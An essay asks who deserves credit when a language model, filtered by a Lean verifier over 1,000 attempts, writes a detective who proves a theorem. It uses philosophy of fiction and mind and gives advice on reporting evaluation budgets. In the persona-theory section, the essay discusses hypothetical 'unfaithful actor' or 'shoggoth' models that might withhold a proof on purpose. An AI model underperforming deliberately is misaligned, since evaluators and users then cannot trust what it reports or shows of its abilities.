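Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a detective proves a particular theorem on a suspect's blackboard. The system has a language model write the scene 1,000 times, each time with the proof in Lean code. Each attempt has a 0.3% chance of containing a correct proof. Lean checks them all, and the system shows the user one scene whose proof passed. The chance that at least one passes is:

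1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The figures are invented, but the method is ordinary best-of-n sampling with an exact verifier. The user reads a scene in which a woman glances at the blackboard, picks up the chalk and writes a flawless proof, but doesn't see the 997 or so scenes in which she gets it wrong.

### Removing one part at a time

One way to assign the credit is to change a single part of the system and see what happens to its success rate:

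| Change to the system | Chance of showing a correct proof |
|---|---|
| No change | 95% |
| Show a random scene, unchecked | 0.3% |
| Replace Lean with a learned verifier that accepts 95% of right proofs and 5% of wrong ones | 5.4% |
| Use a weaker model, right 0.003% of the time | 3% |
| Use a stronger model, right 50% of the time | Almost 100% |
| Drop the detective, if the model is then right 0.4% of the time | 98% |
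| Drop the detective, if the model is then right 0.1% of the time | 63% |

The system needs both the model, which writes the proofs, and Lean, which checks them. Without Lean, the thousand scenes still contain about three correct proofs, but the system can't identify them, because the learned verifier accepts those three along with about fifty wrong ones. The system then picks at random among all the accepted proofs.

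Dropping the detective could make the model better or worse at finding proofs. Hu, Rostami and Thomason found that expert characters often lowered accuracy on academic questions, so the model might find more proofs without her. In that case, the detective would have made the proof harder to find, even though she is the only person in the scene who proves anything.

These losses don't give a sensible way to divide the credit. Removing Lean's check lowers the success rate by 94.7 percentage points, and removing the model lowers it by the full 95. The two losses add up to almost 190 points, about twice the system's success rate, because neither part achieves much without the other.

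The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for sharing out what a group achieves together. It adds the members in every possible order and averages what each one contributes on arrival. The model contributes 0.3 points if it comes first and 95 if it comes second, while the verifier contributes nothing if it comes first and 94.7 if it comes second:

model: (0.3 + 95) / 2 ≈ 48 points

verifier: (0 + 94.7) / 2 ≈ 47 points

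But the system also needs the other 999 attempts. If these count as a third part, the rule gives each part about 32 points, although the system hasn't changed. The shares would change again if the list included the people who built Lean, or a mathematician who chose the approach.

The figures in the table can still help someone decide whether to pay for a better model or a better verifier, but they apply only to this combination of parts. With the model that is right half the time, Lean's check adds 50 points instead of 94.7.

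### What is true of the detective

If a quiz asks who Sherlock Holmes was, "a brilliant detective" is correct and "a plodding policeman" is wrong, although Holmes never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) describes a natural explanation, that the correct answer is short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes was a brilliant detective".

In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) proposed a way to tell when such a sentence is true. He considered the possible worlds where someone tells the same story as known fact, and selected those that differ least from ours, or from the world as the story's original community believed it to be. Whatever is true in those worlds is true in the story. In the worlds where someone truthfully reports the blackboard scene, a detective writes a correct proof in a few seconds. So in the story the brilliance is hers, and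 Lean, the language model and the rejected scenes do not exist.

As García-Carpintero explains in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, Lewis held that different acts of storytelling produce different fictions. If each of the 1,000 scenes counts as a telling, there are 1,000 stories, with a successful detective in about three of them and a mistaken one in the rest. The verifier chose which story the user would read, much as Conan Doyle chose Holmes's cases, but it didn't make any of the detectives cleverer.

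A character can also achieve something in a story without the model doing the work. The model could have written "She proved the theorem before breakfast" in a direct answer, without giving a proof, and on Lewis's account it would be just as true in the story that she proved it, provided the theorem is true. A character's achievement is therefore no evidence of what the system can do, unless it is on the page for someone to check.

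An author also can't make a proof on the page correct by declaring it so. Conan Doyle could put a second line of rails wherever he liked, because there are possible worlds with rails there. But an invalid proof is invalid in every possible world, so nobody could truthfully report that the detective proved the theorem with one. In his *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis suggested handling such impossible stories by extracting their consistent parts. If we delete the faulty proof, we are left with a story about a woman whom everyone calls brilliant.

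Readers may also conclude that the detective is bluffing. Lewis discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, an old one-eyed stockman who claims to be the best at riding, branding, shearing and everything else. In the song's story Dave's claims are lies, because the singer is pretending to be a boaster rather than pretending to report the truth. Similarly, a detective who announces a proof may be a genius or a fraud, depending on the kind of story.

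The philosopher Peter van Inwagen distinguishes having a property from being ascribed it. *Frivolous Fictions* (Sanson, 2016) applies this distinction to Holmes, who is a fictional character but not a detective, because the stories only ascribe that property to him. Likewise, the detective at the blackboard appears in a scene that a language model wrote, but she doesn't have the mathematical brilliance that the scene ascribes to her.

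Vallicella (2015), in *Van Inwagen on Fiction, Existence, Properties, Particulars, and Method*, objects to the theory behind this distinction. Van Inwagen believes that fictional characters exist, and his other views imply that they are abstract objects which, like numbers, exist necessarily. If so, Conan Doyle can't have brought Holmes into existence, and a system that writes a scene can't create its detective. This is a serious objection to a theory of what characters are, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between having and ascribing. Sanson makes much the same distinction without supposing that characters exist.

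Comparisons between characters and real things are harder to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictional Entities* (2018) discusses the sentence "Holmes is cleverer than any actual detective". One reading compares how clever Holmes is in the worlds of his stories with how clever real detectives are in ours. Critics reply that we don't usually compare people this way. When we call Stalin crueller than other dictators, we mean Stalin as he was, not as he might have been. But this reading fits a user's claim that the detective is a better mathematician than the model. The detective finds the proof at once in her world, while the model finds it three times in a thousand in ours.

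The proof on the blackboard is real, and if the user copies it down, it proves the theorem in our world too. Lewis made a similar point about possibilities. He found it hard to tell whether a dignified beggar was possible, and thought that a sufficiently detailed story about one could settle the question. The story's author would then have discovered something real by writing fiction. Likewise, somebody or something other than the detective must have found the proof in the blackboard scene.

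### What "the model's power" could mean

The writer janus, whose 2022 essay is the source of the anecdote about the super-smart AI, proposed that a model's own power limits how skilled its simulated characters can be. Under janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to that limit. There is no lower limit, so a powerful model can also play a fool. The thesis extends an older one, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, by adding that agents are in principle predictable.

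The upper limit resembles Vinge's law, with the model in place of the author. What it implies for the detective depends on what "power" means. Cleo Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, separated two things that people call GPT. Static GPT is the trained network, which is a mathematical function:

μ: Tᵏ → Δ(T)

Here T is the set of tokens, k is the number of tokens the network can read at once, and Δ(T) is the set of probability distributions over the next token. One forward pass computes the function. Dynamic GPT generates text by repeatedly sampling a token from the function's output, adding it to the text and dropping the oldest token. Nardo thinks static GPT can do only a fixed amount of work, while dynamic GPT can, for practical purposes, compute anything a computer can.

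If "the model's power" means the power of static GPT, the thesis must be wrong about the detective. A single pass gives the probabilities for one token, and no character can prove a theorem in one token. Writing even a wrong proof requires dynamic GPT, which writes a correct one 0.3% of the time. But dynamic GPT is only part of the system in the example, because it has no verifier and doesn't compare attempts. The whole system runs dynamic GPT 1,000 times, checks the proofs with Lean, and succeeds 95% of the time.

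The thesis is definite only if it specifies the number of attempts and who or what chooses among them. A model could in principle write any proof, so if that were enough to put a proof within the model's power, the limit would exclude nothing. A detective who reliably proves this theorem is beyond the model if it has one attempt, but not if it has 1,000 attempts and Lean to check them.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued with two colleagues in 2023 that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. In a game of twenty questions, for example, the person answering picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A language model may not have settled on one, and if the user regenerates its final answer, it can name a different object that fits all its earlier answers. On this view, a range of characters remains possible, and each token the model samples narrows that range.

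The same applies when the detective picks up the chalk. If the model hasn't yet written any reasoning, it may still be undetermined which proof she will write and whether it will be correct. In 0.3% of the possible continuations she knew the answer, and in the rest she only thought she did. The system picks a continuation in which she knew, and readers then assume she knew all along.

Role-play normally involves an actor as well as a part, so is there an actor here? Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out the possible answers. They work at Anthropic, and their theory is that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, after which further training selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. They distinguish the Assistant from both the underlying model and the complete product that people use. They describe several views of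 what else might be at work:

- On the operating-system view, the model is a neutral engine with no aims, and it no more controls the Assistant than the laws of physics control people.
- On the router view, training adds a simple mechanism that decides which character to play.
- On the actor view, one humanlike character plays another, and may do so unfaithfully, like an actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors.
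- On the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, the model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask.

Which of these views is right matters more for interpreting the detective's failures than her success. If an unfaithful actor or a shoggoth is behind her, she might fail because it withheld the proof. On the operating-system view, nothing behind her has a reason to withhold it. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't settle the matter, though they consider strong versions of the shoggoth view less likely because trained models usually show no consistent goals when they continue ordinary text.

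They also give an example that helps explain the 997 wrong proofs. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to make a mistake, may have been unable to do better, perhaps from not knowing the right temperature, or may have had another purpose, such as including a coded message. Likewise, a model may write a bad proof because it predicts that this detective would blunder, or because it can't find a good one. A better description of the detective might fix the first problem, but only a better model, or more computation, can fix the second. Marks and colleagues say of the Assistant that the character determines what the model is trying to portray, and the model's abilities limit how well it succeeds.

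Reasoning models complicate the division further. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model treats its chain of thought as the character's thinking or as a calculation that helps it write the character. In one of their examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. Its chain of thought confirmed the sum, but its answer first called the sum incorrect and then corrected itself. They suspect that the model had conflicting expectations of the Assistant, that it would say "No" to such questions and that it would be knowledgeable. If the chain of thought was the character's thinking, the Assistant contradicted its own reasoning, whereas if it was the model's calculation, the model did the sum correctly and then wrote the wrong line for the character.

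Training can also carry a character's traits into text that isn't the character's. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its Assistant training, the model typically gave each side about 50% across fifty versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences affected the result even though the user was the one speaking, which makes it harder to separate the character from the model.

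### Does the whole system deserve the credit?

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following an English rulebook to answer questions in Chinese. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. One objection, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese.

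Similarly, the model and Lean can together reliably produce a correct proof of the detective's theorem, though neither can alone. Searle answered the systems reply by having the man memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The man then contains the whole system but still doesn't understand Chinese. Someone who memorised the model and Lean and had the time to run them by hand would also produce a correct proof 95% of the time, perhaps without understanding any of it.

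That objection matters if someone claims that the system understands the proof. It doesn't affect the 95%, which measures how often the system succeeds, whether or not anything in it understands what it is doing. Searle granted from the start that the answers were good.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the brain. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, uses it easily and trusts what he has written in it. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make the main objection, arguing that relying on a tool to think, however heavily, doesn't make the tool part of the thinking.

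Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their argument doesn't make Lean part of the model's mind in this case. Otto reads his notebook and acts on it, but the model never receives Lean's verdicts. Lean checks the proofs after the model has finished, and the system deletes the failures. The argument better suits a chain of thought, where what the model has written shapes what it writes next, and proof search in which Lean's response to each step guides the next one. Two systems could therefore have the same model, verifier and success rate, even though the verifier could count as part of the thinking in only one of them.

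In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. After each message from the user, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence it showed was its programmers'. The usual objection is that nobody could build it, because there are vastly more possible passages of just 100 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because his claim was that intelligence depends on how something produces its answers and not only on what the answers are.

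An engineer can easily build a small version of Block's machine by saving the scene in a file once the system has found its proof. The next time a user asks for that theorem, the system prints the scene at once, without the model or Lean, and the proof is right every time. The detective's lines are the same, and so is the ability that the story ascribes to her, but the file is useless for any other theorem. The credit for the saved scene belongs to the earlier search, and a reader can't tell from a single performance whether that search happened just now or last year.

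Block's conclusion about the programmers doesn't apply to the original system. His programmers had thought of every reply in advance, whereas the people who built the model and Lean may never have seen the detective's theorem. They deserve credit for building a system that can find such proofs, as a teacher deserves some credit for a pupil's discovery, but they didn't find this proof.

For practical purposes, the ability to produce the proof belongs to the whole system, the model wrote the text, and the detective is brilliant only in the story. People can accept all of this whether or not they think machines understand anything.

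### Inferences in both directions

A brilliant character shows what the whole system can do, provided that someone can check the brilliance on the page. It doesn't show what the model can do in one pass, or even in one attempt. If a system with an exact verifier succeeds on a problem with probability S using n independent attempts, the model's success rate in a single attempt is:

p = 1 − (1 − S)^(1/n)

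A 95% success rate could therefore come from very different models:

| Attempts per problem | Single-attempt success rate that gives 95% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

A user who sees only the finished scene can't tell these models apart. The difference appears when a model has no more attempts or no verifier, for example when the detective has to answer in a live conversation or give advice that Lean can't check.

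Conversely, a weak direct answer doesn't show that the whole system would fail. A tester who samples the detective's scene ten times has a 97% chance of seeing ten wrong proofs, and might conclude that the theorem is beyond the detective. Even a hundred failures in a row wouldn't justify that, because they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a single-attempt success rate of up to 3%. At that rate, a system that made 1,000 attempts and checked them with Lean would almost never fail. To be equally confident that such a system would succeed less than 5% of the time, the tester would have to see about 58,000 failures in a row.

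If the system had to rely on the learned verifier that accepts 5% of wrong proofs, it would succeed only 5.4% of the time, and the model's weak direct answer would have been a fair indication of the system's ability. No exact verifier exists for a wise queen's speech, so direct answers are a better guide to what the system can produce there than they are when proofs can be checked exactly.

A character's failures are also poor evidence that the model is weak. If the user had asked for a detective who is hopeless at mathematics, a good portrayal would get the mathematics wrong every time, however able the model. A tester who wants to know the model's limits should therefore try it without a character as well. Even a strong model may produce a weak character, because the character's description may lower the model's accuracy or the answer it reaches in its reasoning may not appear in the character's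 lines.

### Reporting the budget

A test result for a character or a model means little without the computation behind it. "The detective proves 95% of theorems" could describe any row of the last table. A reader needs to know how many attempts the system made at each problem, how long each one was, what chose among them, and whether the system had the verifier's result when it answered or only the testers had it when they marked the answer. If the testers searched 1,000 scenes for a correct proof of each theorem after the test, the 95% measures coverage, and a user without Lean would get a correct proof 0.3% of the time.

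An average single-attempt score can't replace a measurement of the full system, because coverage also depends on how unevenly the successes are spread across problems. With 1,000 attempts at each of a hundred theorems, a model that proves each one 0.3% of the time will prove about 95 of them. A model with the same average that proves one theorem 30% of the time and the others never will prove only one. Testers have to run the system at the larger budget, or at least report the success rate for each problem. A curve of scores at several budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, would show the difference within a few hundred attempts.

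The maximum budget and the average cost can differ as well. If the system checks each scene as soon as the model has written it and stops at the first correct proof, it still succeeds 95% of the time but writes only 317 scenes on average:

(1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) / 0.003 ≈ 317

At 2,000 tokens a scene, that is about 630,000 tokens per theorem, compared with 2 million for writing all 1,000 scenes. The theorems also have to be new to the system, because otherwise it might only be repeating a saved proof. A report of the detective's result might read: "We gave one model the detective prompt and up to 1,000 attempts of 2,000 tokens per theorem, stopping at the first proof Lean accepted. It proved 95% of new theorems, using an average of 630,000 tokens per theorem. With only one attempt per theorem, it proved 0.3% with the same prompt and 0.4% without the character."
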